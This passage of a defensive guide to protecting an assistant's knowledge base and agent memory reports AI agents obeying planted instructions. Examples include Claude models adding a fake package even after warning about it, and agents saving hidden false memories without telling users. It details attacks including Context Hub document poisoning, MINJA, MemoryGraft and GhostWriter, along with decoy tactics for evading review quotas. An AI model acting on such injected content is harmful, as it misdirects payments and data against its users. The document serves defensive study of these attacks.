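| Read the chunk | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Add a chunk | Refused | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |
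| Overwrite the text | Refused | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Change a label | Refused | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Delete the chunk | Refused | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Delete the whole collection | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Grant someone a right | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

That makes 35 attempts, of which the system should refuse 28 and allow 7. The tester needs the 7 allowed attempts to confirm that the test itself works. If the tester has the wrong network address, all 35 attempts will fail, and someone who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that the permissions were correct.

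The tester should record why each attempt failed. A "permission denied" error shows that the permissions blocked the write, while a timeout or a missing table does not. Qdrant's audit log records the reason for each refusal, but it is off by default. Pinecone's *Security overview* lists the creation of indexes and keys among the logged events, but not changes to individual chunks. In PostgreSQL, trying to update a row hidden by a row policy changes nothing and produces no error, so the tester should read the chunk again through the auditor's account after each attempt.

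Role changes in Azure AI Search can take five to ten minutes to apply, so a test run right after a change may measure the old permissions.

### Trying to change a marked answer

The 35 attempts show what each account can do, but not whether a developer can get hold of a more powerful one. To test this, the company adds a harmless document to the copy's payments collection that says "The code word for the assistant test is heron." It then creates a test account with the same groups and access as an ordinary developer's. Starting from that account, a tester tries to make the assistant give the code word as "otter" without a second person's approval.

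The tester can use anything that a developer can read or reach, including:

- uploading a chunk with the marked chunk's identifier, or labelling the marked chunk "superseded"
- editing the source file or saving a newer-looking document beside it
- changing the chunk size, the list of sources, an alias or the system prompt
- searching code, the wiki and build settings for a working key
- joining a group that has write access, or resetting the password of someone in it

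After each attempt, the tester runs a sync, asks the assistant for the code word and looks at the five chunks that the search returned. The tester needs to see the chunks because a model may happen to give the right answer even with a false chunk in its prompt.

The invented company would fail this test within minutes, even if all 35 earlier results were correct. The tester would find the ingestion key in the code repository, log in as `payments_ingest` and change the code word. PostgreSQL would correctly allow the change, because that role is supposed to have write access.

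### What counts as a pass

The company passes if all 35 results match the table and no route changes the marked answer without another person's approval. Matching 34 out of 35 is a fail, because an attacker needs only one way in. The company also fails if the assistant starts saying it doesn't know the code word, because the tester has then deleted or hidden the document. An approved change from "heron" to "otter" has to go through, or employees will probably look for ways around the controls.

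The 35 attempts are easy to automate, so the company could run them every week. PostgreSQL's `has_table_privilege` function checks whether a role has a given right without trying to use it, so it is safe to run on production every night. The marked-answer test needs a person with some imagination, and once a quarter seems reasonable for an assistant that gives payment instructions.

Both tests should also be run after any restore from a backup, which can bring back old permissions, and after any change to the roles, keys, connected sources or ingestion program, including changes made by the supplier. For example, on 13 July 2026, Pinecone renamed its project role "User" to "Project manager" without changing its permissions, which include writing to all the project's data. A script that searched only for the old role name could have reported that nobody had the role.

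## Approving changes before they reach the index

Even perfect database permissions can't stop a false rule that arrives through the ingestion program, because that program needs write access. To stop one, the company needs an approval gate, which holds each change until an identity other than its author accepts it.

### One change on its way through the gate

Suppose an analyst in the finance team wants to add a sentence to the bank-details procedure, telling staff to note the time of the phone call. Her change would go through six steps:

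1. She saves the new version in SharePoint, and the system turns it into a proposal. It takes her name from her login, so she can't enter someone else's, and records which version she started from.
2. The system copies the file into a holding area, a store that the assistant can't search. A parser with no key to the index extracts the text there.
3. Programs check the extracted text. They mark every difference from the current version, look for hidden text and for instructions addressed to the model, and try the change on a copy of the index to see which chunks it would bring into the top five.
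4. The head of accounts reads the marked differences and the labels. The system won't let the analyst review her own change, even if she is also an approver.
5. He accepts the change by signing an approval record with a private key, a secret number on a device that only he uses.
6. The ingestion program checks the signature, cuts the text into chunks and writes them to the index. With them it stores a provenance record, which states where each chunk came from, who changed it, who approved it and when.

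Deletions and changes to labels or search settings should go through the same approval process. A deletion gives the reviewer no new text to read, so the system should show which chunks would replace the deleted text in search results.

An ordinary SharePoint sync would bypass all six steps. The company therefore has to disconnect the finance folder from the index and sync the index from a store that holds only approved versions.

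### What the approver signs

Suppose the head of accounts approves a file called "Supplier bank details" at 10:00. At 10:05 a thief saves a different version under the same name, and at 10:30 the sync copies that version into the index. If the approval is tied only to the file's name, it also applies to the thief's version, which the head of accounts has never seen.

A cryptographic hash closes this gap. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but adding one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash. The approver signs the hash, and the ingestion program calculates it again just before writing. It publishes the change only if the signature is valid and

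$$H(t')=H(t),\qquad H(m')=H(m),\qquad v'=v,\qquad a\ne b$$

where $t$ is the approved text, $m$ its labels and destination, and $v$ the version it replaces. The same letters with a dash stand for what the program finds at the moment of writing, $a$ is the author and $b$ the approver. The condition on $v$ stops a thief from resubmitting an old procedure that somebody genuinely approved in 2019.

Hashing the original file would stop the 10:05 swap, but it wouldn't catch text that the reviewer can't see. A PDF can contain white words on a white page, and a Word file can contain hidden paragraphs. Xu and colleagues list an attack tool, PhantomText Toolkit, that hides content at this stage, when programs load files for the index. If the head of accounts opened such a PDF in an ordinary viewer, he would see the correct procedure and approve it. The file's hash would still match at 10:30, and the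 parser would add the hidden sentence to the index. He therefore has to read the extracted text, and the hash has to cover that text. The review screen should also show characters that are normally invisible.

A new version of the parser may extract different text from an unchanged file. An approval tied to the text then lapses, which is safe but could create a lot of work. If an update altered the spacing in all 3,000 payment chunks, reviewing them again at four minutes each would take 200 hours. A program can compare the old and new text and accept differences that are only in spacing. If 1% of the chunks also differ in other ways, reviewers have 30 to read, which takes two hours. The approval record should also include the chunk boundaries, so that changing the chunk size requires a new approval.

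The private key belongs on a separate device, such as a hardware token, because a second person's approval adds little if both people use the same laptop.

### What automatic checks catch

Programs can check all 400 daily changes, so it would be convenient if they could also judge them. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tested a program that examines retrieved passages for tampering, and they suggest running it on documents before indexing as well. It looks for five signs: phrases that override instructions, odd formatting, a document whose two halves contradict each other, documents that contradict their neighbours, and text whose embedding is far from the rest. These give an estimated probability of poison, $P$, which goes into a trust score:

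$$T=0.4F+0.35C+0.25(1-P)$$

$F$ measures how well the passages support the model's answer, and $C$ measures how well they agree with each other. The program raises an alarm when the score falls below 0.5. It also cuts the score by up to 40% when $P$ is above 0.7.

Giri and colleagues altered 30% of the documents in two collections, one of general questions from the public test TruthfulQA and one of 40 secure-coding rules. The table shows how many of the altered documents the program caught.

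| Alteration | General questions | Secure-coding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Added an instruction | 100% | 100% |
| Added a contradicting statement | 53% | 0% |
| Added misleading qualifiers | 20% | 0% |
| Swapped a name or number | 0% | 58% |

The formula explains the difference between the top and bottom rows for general questions. Added instructions gave an average $P$ of about 0.99. At that level the score can't exceed 0.46, even if $F$ and $C$ are perfect, so the program always raises an alarm. Swapped facts gave an average $P$ of about 0.32, which lowers the score by only 0.08.

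The 58% for swapped facts in the coding rules came with 17 false alarms among 68 clean samples, and only 7 of the 24 alarms were right. At that false-alarm rate, the invented company's reviewers would get about 100 false alarms a day. Added instructions are much easier to separate from clean text, with only one false alarm among 85 clean samples of general questions.

These are small tests. Each run on general questions had about 15 altered documents, so a program that caught none of them might still catch up to 20% in a larger test. Giri and colleagues also counted a miss when the search never retrieved the altered document, which makes the program look somewhat worse than it is. But they made the alterations with simple rules and didn't try the optimised passages a skilled attacker would write.

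The most worrying change to the bank-details procedure would be replacing "phone" with "email", which is close to swapping a fact. A plain comparison of the two versions will always highlight the new word, but only somebody who knows how the company pays suppliers can judge whether it is right. No published test seems to measure how often such people catch a planted sentence in their own company's documents.

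### Context Hub: a test that started behind the gate

Context Hub is a service that gives AI coding agents up-to-date documentation for APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. Andrew Ng, founder of DeepLearning.AI, launched it as an open tool, according to InfoWorld's *Context Hub vulnerable to supply chain attacks, says tester*. Anyone can propose a document on GitHub, but a maintainer has to approve and merge it before it reaches the agents.

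In March 2026, the developer Mickey Shmueli tested what a poisoned document could do there and described the test in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. He wrote two false guides, one for the bank-connection service Plaid and one for the payment service Stripe. Each recommended a software package that didn't exist and told the agent to add it to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that later sessions and other developers' agents would read.

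Shmueli ran three of Anthropic's Claude models on both guides at four effort levels, ten times each, for 240 runs. Every run used an isolated container with a freshly reset folder, and a script searched the resulting files for the package's name. Each table cell is out of 40 runs.

| Result | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake package in the project's files, Plaid | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Fake package in the project's files, Stripe | 40 | 14 | 0 |
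| Fake package in CLAUDE.md, Plaid | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Fake package in CLAUDE.md, Stripe | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Warned the developer, Plaid | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Warned the developer, Stripe | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Warnings didn't reliably prevent the damage. In some runs, Sonnet told the developer that the package looked suspicious but added it anyway. Similarly, the models in Yu and colleagues' tests detected contradictions but still repeated the false claim. Opus never put the package in the code but wrote it into CLAUDE.md in 15 of the Stripe runs. If the invented company uses a model to check proposals, a warning from the model must therefore hold the change back until a person decides, not just add a note to a log.

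The rates warrant some caution. Shmueli's prompt told the agents to follow the setup steps in the documentation, which made them more likely to comply. He names only the model families, not the versions, and newer models may behave differently. He also develops LAP, a competing tool that accepts no community documents, and disclosed this interest in the result.

More importantly, he served both guides from his own disk instead of submitting them to Context Hub, so no maintainer had the chance to reject them. Like the ContextCrush flaw, the test shows what can happen after a poisoned document gets through review. It doesn't show how likely one is to get through.

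ThreatCluster's *Context Hub Vulnerability Exposes AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that 58 of 97 closed proposals were merged and treats this as a sign of high risk. But a merge rate of 60% is almost no evidence of how good the review was. If 58 proposals were good and 39 bad, a perfect reviewer would merge 60% of them, and a reviewer who tossed a slightly weighted coin would merge about as many. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing how many bad proposals were submitted and how many of those were merged.

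The self-merges are better evidence. Shmueli found that some core team members merged their own documents almost immediately, which shows that the same person could write a change and approve its entry. A colleague may have approved some of them first, but had little time to do so. Shmueli told reporters that he couldn't "say for certain what happens internally", according to SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks*. If core members could merge without a colleague's approval, an attacker who stole one core member's account could do the same, however carefully the team reviewed proposals from strangers. Meanwhile, three proposed security fixes, including one to verify that documents hadn't changed, were open and had received no review.

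The invented company can measure how often its reviewers catch dangerous changes by submitting test proposals. Twice a week, someone outside the review team submits a change with one dangerous error, and the system keeps it out of the index even if a reviewer approves it. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 such changes in a year, their true catch rate is probably between about 83% and 95%. The test changes should resemble a real attack, because a reviewer who catches every crude error may still miss a change that replaces "phone" with "email".

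### Grok: a change that went around the review

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began replying to X users about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot that answers on X. According to xAI's statement, quoted by VentureBeat, the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

xAI wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident," a statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) also quotes. xAI didn't name the person responsible or explain how they got around the review, and nobody outside the company can check its account.

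The text was in a system prompt rather than a knowledge base, so it accompanied every question without having to rank in the top five. The approval problem is the same, though. xAI's account implies that somebody could change the live prompt without passing review, so the review depended at least partly on people choosing to use it.

The invented company would be in this position if it built the six steps but left the ingestion key in the repository that 60 employees can read. The head of accounts would never see a change made with that key. The company has to remove the other routes first, then run a nightly check for chunks without a valid approval.

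xAI promised measures to ensure that employees can't change the prompt without review, and a monitoring team on duty around the clock, according to Cheddar. It also began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub. Newsday found an instruction there to be "extremely skeptical". Publication lets outsiders object to a bad prompt, but they can't see whether the published text is the one in use.

### What Wikipedia's review shows about delay

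The best evidence on approving changes at scale comes from Wikipedia. Twenty-four of its language editions have used a system called FlaggedRevs, which holds back edits by new or anonymous contributors until a trusted volunteer accepts them. Until then, readers see the last accepted version. English Wikipedia uses a similar system, Pending Changes, on a much smaller scale.

Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, compared 17 Wikipedia editions in the 12 months before and after each adopted FlaggedRevs. They counted publicly visible edits that somebody later reversed. For contributors without accounts, this number fell immediately by 1.8 standard deviations, which is large compared with the usual month-to-month variation. The system guarantees this result to some extent, since a bad edit that a volunteer reverses in the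 queue never becomes visible.

Review put off few contributors. Editors without accounts may have made fewer edits, but the researchers found no clear drop among newly registered editors, and the share of newcomers who came back fell only slightly. The researchers also found no evidence that contributors learned to write better edits because somebody would check them.

The median wait for review of an anonymous edit was two hours on German Wikipedia, which had 19,994 people with review rights, and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, which had 2,422. A 13-day wait would be dangerous for a company's payment rules, because the assistant would keep giving the old rule after finance had corrected it. High staffing costs and technical problems led the Wikimedia Foundation to stop new installations in April 2017.

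Turning the system on also created work, because it sent many old edits to the reviewers. If the invented company had all 1 million of its existing chunks reviewed, the work would take about 67,000 hours, so it should start with the 3,000 payment chunks.

Tran and colleagues treat an edit as bad if someone reversed it, so a well-written false edit that nobody noticed counts as good. Their results are therefore mainly evidence about vandalism and careless writing, and can't show how often reviewers accept falsehoods.

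German Wikipedia reduces reviewers' work by automatically exempting editors from review after at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments. This makes sense against anonymous vandals, but it would be a mistake for payment documents because an attacker who steals an exempt account can also skip review. Attackers would especially want the account of someone like a finance analyst with ten years' service, who would have earned the exemption long ago.

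### A queue of 400 changes

Suppose a reviewer at the invented company needs four minutes for an average change. Reviewing all 400 daily changes would take about 27 hours. Two full-time reviewers who each manage six hours of careful reading a day could check 180 changes. The other 220 would wait, and after a five-day week the queue would hold 1,100. Long before then, the reviewers would probably start approving changes without reading them.

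Reviewing only the riskiest 5% means 20 changes and 80 minutes a day, which two people can share. The other 380 changes enter the index after automatic checks alone, so choosing this option means accepting some poisoning. For example, a false page about parental leave could reach employees without any reviewer having read it.

The company should choose the 5% by what a change could affect, rather than by who wrote it. On an average day, its rules might select these:

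| Reason for review | Changes a day |
|---|---|
| Edits and deletions in the payments collection | 5 |
| Prompts, labels, connected sources and search settings | 3 |
| Other documents that would enter the top ten for a test question about payments | 5 |
| Text that looks like instructions to the model | 5 |
| Random sample of everything else | 2 |

The third rule catches the marketing page called "New process for supplier bank details" even if nobody predicted that marketing would be risky. The system adds the page to a copy of the index, runs a few hundred payment questions and checks the results. It should search all three collections together, because the assistant sometimes sends a payment question to the wrong one.

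### How an attacker could stay outside the 5%

An attacker who knows the rules will look for a change that won't be selected for review. A fixed quota is the easiest to exploit. If the system scores every change and sends the top 20 to a reviewer, an attacker can submit 20 alarming decoys, such as pages full of instructions to the model. The false page the attacker wants to add then ranks 21st and enters the index without review. The company should review every change that meets a rule, even if that means 40 changes on a bad day. The decoys would take reviewers another 80 minutes, but they would also attract attention. Limiting the number of open proposals per account would also help.

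The third rule covers the top ten results because a passage ranked just below the top five can move up later. Suppose a thief's false chunk scores 0.73 for the clerk's question. It ranks sixth, behind the chunk at 0.74, so a check of only the top five would miss it. A week later, the thief proposes deleting an outdated note about invoice dates, which scores 0.79. The deletion looks harmless, but once someone approves it, the false chunk moves into the top five and enters the prompt. The system should therefore repeat the test questions after deletions too, and show the reviewer which chunks move up.

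The attacker can also write a page that targets questions outside the test. The page might rank 30th for the test question "A supplier has emailed us new bank details" but first for "Our printer firm has switched banks, can I update the record?" Drawing fresh test questions from real conversations each week makes this harder. Someone with a stolen developer account may be able to read those questions, so the company should keep them where developers have no access.

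Someone with a finance account can't avoid review, but may be able to weaken a rule through a series of changes that each look too small to matter. "Staff must phone the supplier" becomes "staff should phone the supplier", then "should phone where practical", and a month later "should phone or email". A reviewer who compares each edit only with the previous version may accept them all, so for payment documents the review screen should also show how the text differs from a year ago.

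Labels that authors supply are another weak point. In Context Hub's documents, the contributor could declare the source "official". If the invented company's review rules relied on a department label typed by the author, a thief could mark a payment rule as a marketing page. The system has to derive the department from the folder and the login. Changes to the review rules also need approval, since anyone who can edit those rules can keep changes from reaching reviewers.

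The random sample is unlikely to catch a particular attack, because reviewers check only 2 of about 380 unselected changes, or about 0.5%. But the sample covers roughly 500 changes a year, and if reviewers find payment advice among them, the company learns that its rules have a gap.

### Urgent changes

Suppose the finance team learns at five o'clock on a Friday that criminals are impersonating one of its largest suppliers. The team wants the assistant to tell staff immediately to refuse any new bank details from that supplier. Nobody will accept an approval process that delays this warning until Monday.

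For urgent changes, the company can keep an approver on call who promises to answer within 15 minutes. The change still goes through the same six steps, but with a shorter wait. Attackers often claim urgency, so the system should show the approver at least as much information as usual. Somebody should also count the urgent requests each month, because if a third of all changes are marked urgent, authors are probably using the fast route to avoid the queue.

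If no approver answers, one person could have the right to stop the assistant from answering payment questions. The clerk would then see a fixed message telling her to call the finance team. A thief could use this right to inconvenience staff but not to insert a false rule, as long as nobody can edit the message, including its phone number, without approval. The block should expire after a few hours unless a second person extends it.

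Some companies may prefer to publish an urgent change immediately and remove it if nobody approves it within two hours. That is reasonable for the canteen's opening times but a bad idea for supplier payments. The assistant gets about 20 questions about new bank details in an eight-hour day, so about five employees could receive a false rule before it was removed.

### What signatures and provenance records prove

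A valid signature proves only that someone with the head of accounts' key approved this exact text. Someone else may have used the key, he may not have read the text carefully, or the text may be false. If an analyst persuades him that phoning suppliers is out of date and he signs the new rule, his signature will still be valid.

Several research systems use cryptography to protect the path into the index. Patil (2026) compares poisoning to software supply chain attacks, in which attackers insert malicious code into a product before it reaches customers. His system for government assistants, RAGShield, requires a cryptographic attestation for each document and rejects documents that are unsigned or forged. This would stop an attacker who can save files in, say, a finance folder but can't sign them, though not one who also has the signing key.

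D-RAG, by Andersen, Avalos, Dagher and Long, adds a review of the content. According to *TrustRAG* (2026), it divides knowledge into communities by subject, and experts in each field must validate data before it enters the database. The experts don't learn who proposed an entry, and their individual votes stay secret. This secrecy relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, and on encryption that allows calculations on encrypted votes. A blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can alter unnoticed, then coordinates the ranking of documents and the writing of answers.

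Secret votes make it harder for a senior colleague to put pressure on reviewers. But D-RAG also hides who proposed a change, which can be a useful clue. If a developer's account proposed a new rule about bank details, the head of accounts should be suspicious, but he wouldn't know where the proposal came from. The experts' agreement is evidence that the text is true, but they can all be wrong, and the blockchain only preserves a record that they agreed.

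Proof-Carrying Answers, Shukla and Joshi's system for tying an answer to its evidence, operates when an answer is produced, after changes have reached the index. Such a system might show the clerk that her answer came from a particular chunk of the bank-details procedure. The proof would be just as valid if that chunk contained the false rule about email.

Even with an unbroken chain of proofs, passages that the answer doesn't cite can influence it. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that this can happen when every retrieved document is authentic and every citation is genuine. The assistant might cite the official procedure to the clerk but take part of its advice from a marketing page in the same prompt. An auditor who checked only the cited source would find nothing wrong.

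The records are still useful when the text turns out to be false, because they link it to a key and a time. If the company discovers that a thief has been using the head of accounts' key since 3 March, it can list every change approved with that key since then and find the text each one replaced in the version history.

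## When AI agents and users' questions write to the store

In the role table, the answering service can read the production index but can't change it. That separation holds only if the assistant saves nothing from its conversations. Many assistants are now agents, meaning programs in which a language model chooses its own steps, such as opening an email or searching a folder, and saves notes for later. These notes may include a user's preferences, a fact from a document or a record of how the agent solved a task. For each new question, the agent retrieves similar notes and adds them to the prompt, as it does with document chunks.

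The notes an agent saves to the store, known as its memory, are part of the knowledge base. The agent writes them under its own account, but their content depends on what people ask it and give it to read. A person without write permission can therefore cause a write by typing a question or sending an email.

Suppose the invented company's developers let the assistant search its chat histories, now kept in a separate database, for useful past answers. That database becomes a second index, and everyone who can ask a question can in effect write to it. The number of identities with effective write access would grow from 740 to more than 2,000, without any change on the first index's permissions page.

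### MINJA: poisoning a shared memory with questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests MINJA, an attack carried out by an ordinary user of an agent. The attacker can't edit the agent's memory or alter other users' questions. The attack requires all users to share one memory, which is common because it lets the agent learn from everyone's tasks.

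An attacker who wants a hospital's agent to confuse patient A with patient B can ask an ordinary question about patient A and add that A's data is now saved under B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the question and the reasoning as a past task. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the addition slightly each time. Each time, the agent finds its earlier record, copies the reasoning, and saves a new record. After four or five rounds the addition is gone, so the saved question looks normal, but the reasoning saved with it still leads to B. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves that record as an example to follow.

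Dong and colleagues used 10 or 15 attack questions for each target and mixed them with 30 or 50 harmless questions from other users. The table shows how often the agent saved the false reasoning and how often it later used that reasoning to answer someone else.

| Agent's task | Model | False reasoning saved | Later answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, patients swapped | GPT-4 | 96% | 57% |
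| Hospital records, drugs swapped | GPT-4 | 99% | 90% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96% | 77% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99% | 99% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 69% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 69% |

The averages are 98.2% and 76.8%. The shopping agent saved only tasks that its user judged successful. In an attack, the user is the attacker, so the same person proposes the record and approves it.

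The memories in these tests were almost empty at the start, which helped the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the patient swap on GPT-4o mini. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory, but less than 7% of the time when the memory already held six correct records, two of them about the same patient. The search mostly returned the correct records. The success rate rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three and the attacker sent four poisoned questions instead of two.

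This was a small test with one pair of patients. Dong and colleagues' own results are more mixed. When they raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the patient swap's success rate fell from 69% to 31%, but the drug swap and the shopping attack stayed above 80%. A well-filled memory probably helps most where it already has good records on the exact subject, and less with a supplier the company has only just started using.

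### MemoryGraft: poisoning through a document

MINJA requires the attacker to talk to the agent, but the attacker in *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) only supplies a document, such as a software project's README file. Srivastava and He tested the attack on DataInterpreter, MetaGPT's data-analysis agent, running on GPT-4o.

The document looks like ordinary advice but contains a block of code. The agent runs the code, which builds a memory of 100 harmless records and 10 poisoned ones. Each poisoned record describes a bad shortcut as a past success and carries the labels "validated" and "safe". One recommends skipping the checks on a data file and marking them as passed.

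Srivastava and He then asked the agent 12 ordinary questions. It retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the memory. The agent searched by keywords and by embeddings and combined the results, so a poisoned record needed to rank high in only one of the two searches.

The 47.9% figure measures retrieval. Srivastava and He say that the agent then copied the shortcuts, but they don't report how often. The attacker also has to know which files the agent will read. If an agent runs code from a stranger's document, that is a bigger risk than a poisoned memory, because the code could do anything the agent's account can do. The invented company should treat such an agent like its parser and give it no key to the index.

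Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign the record of each task it completes and ignore unsigned records, but they haven't tested this. Signing should stop MemoryGraft if the attacker's code can't reach the signing key. It would do little against MINJA, where the agent produces the false record itself and would sign it.

### Emails that become memories

Tests on models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o give no reason to think the problem has gone away. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied office agents that watch a user's inbox. Their attack, GhostWriter, needs only an email or a calendar invitation. In one example, the email says a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

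They ran 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On average, the agents saved the false content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were more vulnerable than the two older models. The most resistant memory system, ExpeL, treats memories as examples of past work instead of facts, but the rates for it still ranged from 28% to 63%.

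Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, trained a model to write emails that make an agent save a false memory without alerting the user. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the memory, didn't reveal it in its reply, and acted on it in a later session. One email was enough in 87.5% of 56 test cases for the personal agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6.

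Such agents normally hide their intermediate steps, and they may check the inbox on a schedule while the user is away. Few people read an agent's memory files afterwards. A company therefore can't treat a user's silence as approval.

### Forcepoint's demonstration and real attacks

In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, published by the security company Forcepoint, Faizan describes a demonstration with a travel assistant. A web page about flight delays contains hidden text that names a fake company as the official emergency booking provider, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, a user with a cancelled flight asks for help, and the assistant recommends the fake company.

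Forcepoint sells products that protect against this kind of threat, and its evidence is thin. The code is a short script that Faizan himself calls a concept, and it contains no language model. It searches the page for set phrases, stores the text that follows them and prints it back, so the "vulnerable agent" is bound to fail. The script illustrates the mechanism well but can't show how often the attack would work on a real assistant.

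Criminals may not be doing this much yet. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says that attackers don't use the technique widely and that most demonstrations come from researchers. But Microsoft (2026) reports numerous real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories, for example through hidden instructions in websites' "Summarize with AI" buttons. The report doesn't show how often these attempts worked, and they concern recommendations, so Kasabji could still be right about fraud. A company that lets its agents remember what they read on the web should still expect some covert advertising.

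### Letting a model decide what to save

The easiest defence to add is a second model that judges each memory before the agent saves it. Torres and colleagues built three versions of this check. The middle one asks a model to rate four things from 0 to 1: how useful the memory is ($u$), how reliable it seems ($r$), how far it resembles an instruction ($t$) and how trustworthy its origin is ($o$). It then calculates

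$$U=0.6u+0.4r,\qquad V=t(1-o)$$

and saves the memory if its usefulness $U$ is above 0.4 and its vulnerability $V$ is below 0.6.

Suppose a stranger emails the invented company to say that staff should accept new bank details by email. This is an instruction ($t=1$) from an untrusted sender ($o=0.2$), so $V$ is 0.8 and the check rejects it. Suppose instead that the stranger writes only that a supplier has a new phone number. The scoring guide gives contact information a $t$ of 0.1, so $V$ is 0.08. If the model finds the number essential but unreliable, $U$ is 0.6 and the agent saves it. A clerk who asks the assistant for the supplier's number and calls it to confirm the new account would then reach the thief.

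In the tests, this version still let most attacks through with GPT-5.4 mini. The strictest version, which uses seven ratings and a second judge, cut the share of false memories saved to 15% on average for three of the four models. With another check at retrieval, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded with those models, and the agents' usefulness barely fell.

That is a real improvement, but Torres and colleagues didn't test attackers who know about the check. An outsider can also try again. If each email had an independent 10% chance of planting a false memory, ten emails would have a 65% chance of planting at least one.

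The result also depends heavily on which model judges the memories. The fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, saved 77% of the false memories under the strictest version. When Sunil and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score candidate memories for trust, it rejected all 23, including the harmless ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82, of which 54 were poisoned, and gave every one a perfect score.

### Design choices for an agent's memory

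*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving a lot makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison. Every restriction on memory therefore reduces performance somewhat, and the company has to decide where the added protection is worth it.

Giving each user a private memory blocks MINJA, because the agent never retrieves one person's records for another. An attacker would have to take over the victim's account first. Private memory doesn't block GhostWriter, which puts the false memory straight into the victim's own store, but it does limit the damage to that person. The drawback is that users can't benefit from what their colleagues teach the agent. If one clerk teaches it how to read a supplier's odd invoices, the other clerks have to teach it again.

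Storing agents' notes in a separate low-trust collection lets searches on sensitive subjects exclude them. The invented company could put all notes there and answer payment questions only from approved payment documents. None of the attacks described here could then change those answers, as long as the assistant recognises that the question is about payments. The searches would also miss useful notes, such as one saying that a supplier's accountant is away until Monday. The assistant could show such notes separately with a warning, but under Biba's read rule it could not use them in an approved answer.

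The company can also let agents propose shared entries but not publish them. A false memory then reaches other people only if a reviewer accepts it. In PostgreSQL, the agent's role would be able to insert rows into a table of proposals but not write to the payments table. If all 200 daily conversations about payments produced a proposal, reviewers would need more than 13 hours a day at four minutes per proposal. Letting the agent make a proposal only when an employee asks would be more realistic, since five proposals a day would take 20 minutes to review.

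Reviewing entries one by one can also miss an attack spread across several of them. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes EvoBreak, an attack that plants several experiences, each harmless by itself. One note might say that a supplier now writes from a new email address, and another that the company accepts invoices from that address without further checks. A reviewer is more likely to spot the attack if the screen shows related entries together.

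Expiry dates limit how long a false memory stays in the store. A 14-day limit would have blocked the attack in Forcepoint's example, which relied on a month-long wait. Dong and colleagues point out that expiry wouldn't stop an attacker who plants the memory just before the victim's question. Expiry also deletes correct records, which protected the agent in Sunil and colleagues' test. The company could let unconfirmed notes expire after 14 days and keep confirmed ones for longer. Using a note shouldn't postpone its expiry, or a false note about a common question would never expire.

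Finally, the system can record the input behind each entry, including the email or page, its sender, the time and the user whose agent read it. Other controls depend on this record, though it blocks nothing by itself. For example, the system can't enforce a rule such as "nothing from outside email enters the payments collection" without a record of where each entry came from. A program outside the model should write the record, since a poisoned email could cause the model to name a different source. Keeping the record hardly makes the system less useful, but the company has to keep a copy of emails that people may have wanted to delete.

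### A supplier's email that would become a payment rule

The invented company gives the accounts team an agent that reads incoming supplier emails, summarises them and saves anything colleagues may need. At 9:00 an email arrives that appears to come from a regular supplier. Most of it is about a late delivery, but near the end the sender writes that, as agreed with the accounts team, a reply quoting the invoice number is now enough to confirm new bank details.

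The agent's summary reads, "New bank details can be confirmed by email with the invoice number." It leaves out who made the claim and that the rule was about one supplier, so it sounds like company policy.

| Time | Agent with direct write rights | Agent with proposal-only rights |
|---|---|---|
| 9:01 | Writes the summary to the payments collection | Sends the summary to the holding area with the email attached |
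| 9:30 | A clerk asks about new bank details, and the false rule ranks first with 0.86 | The clerk asks the same question, and the genuine procedure ranks first with 0.84 |
| 11:00 | About five employees have asked similar questions | The head of accounts sees that the rule contradicts the procedure and rejects it |
| Friday | About 100 questions in five days have brought up the false rule | The false rule has never been in the index |

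Direct write rights let the false rule enter the store even if nobody at the company does anything wrong or opens the email, and the permission tests would still pass. If the assistant followed the false rule as often as the agents in Torres and colleagues' tests acted on false memories, about 60 of the 100 answers would be wrong.

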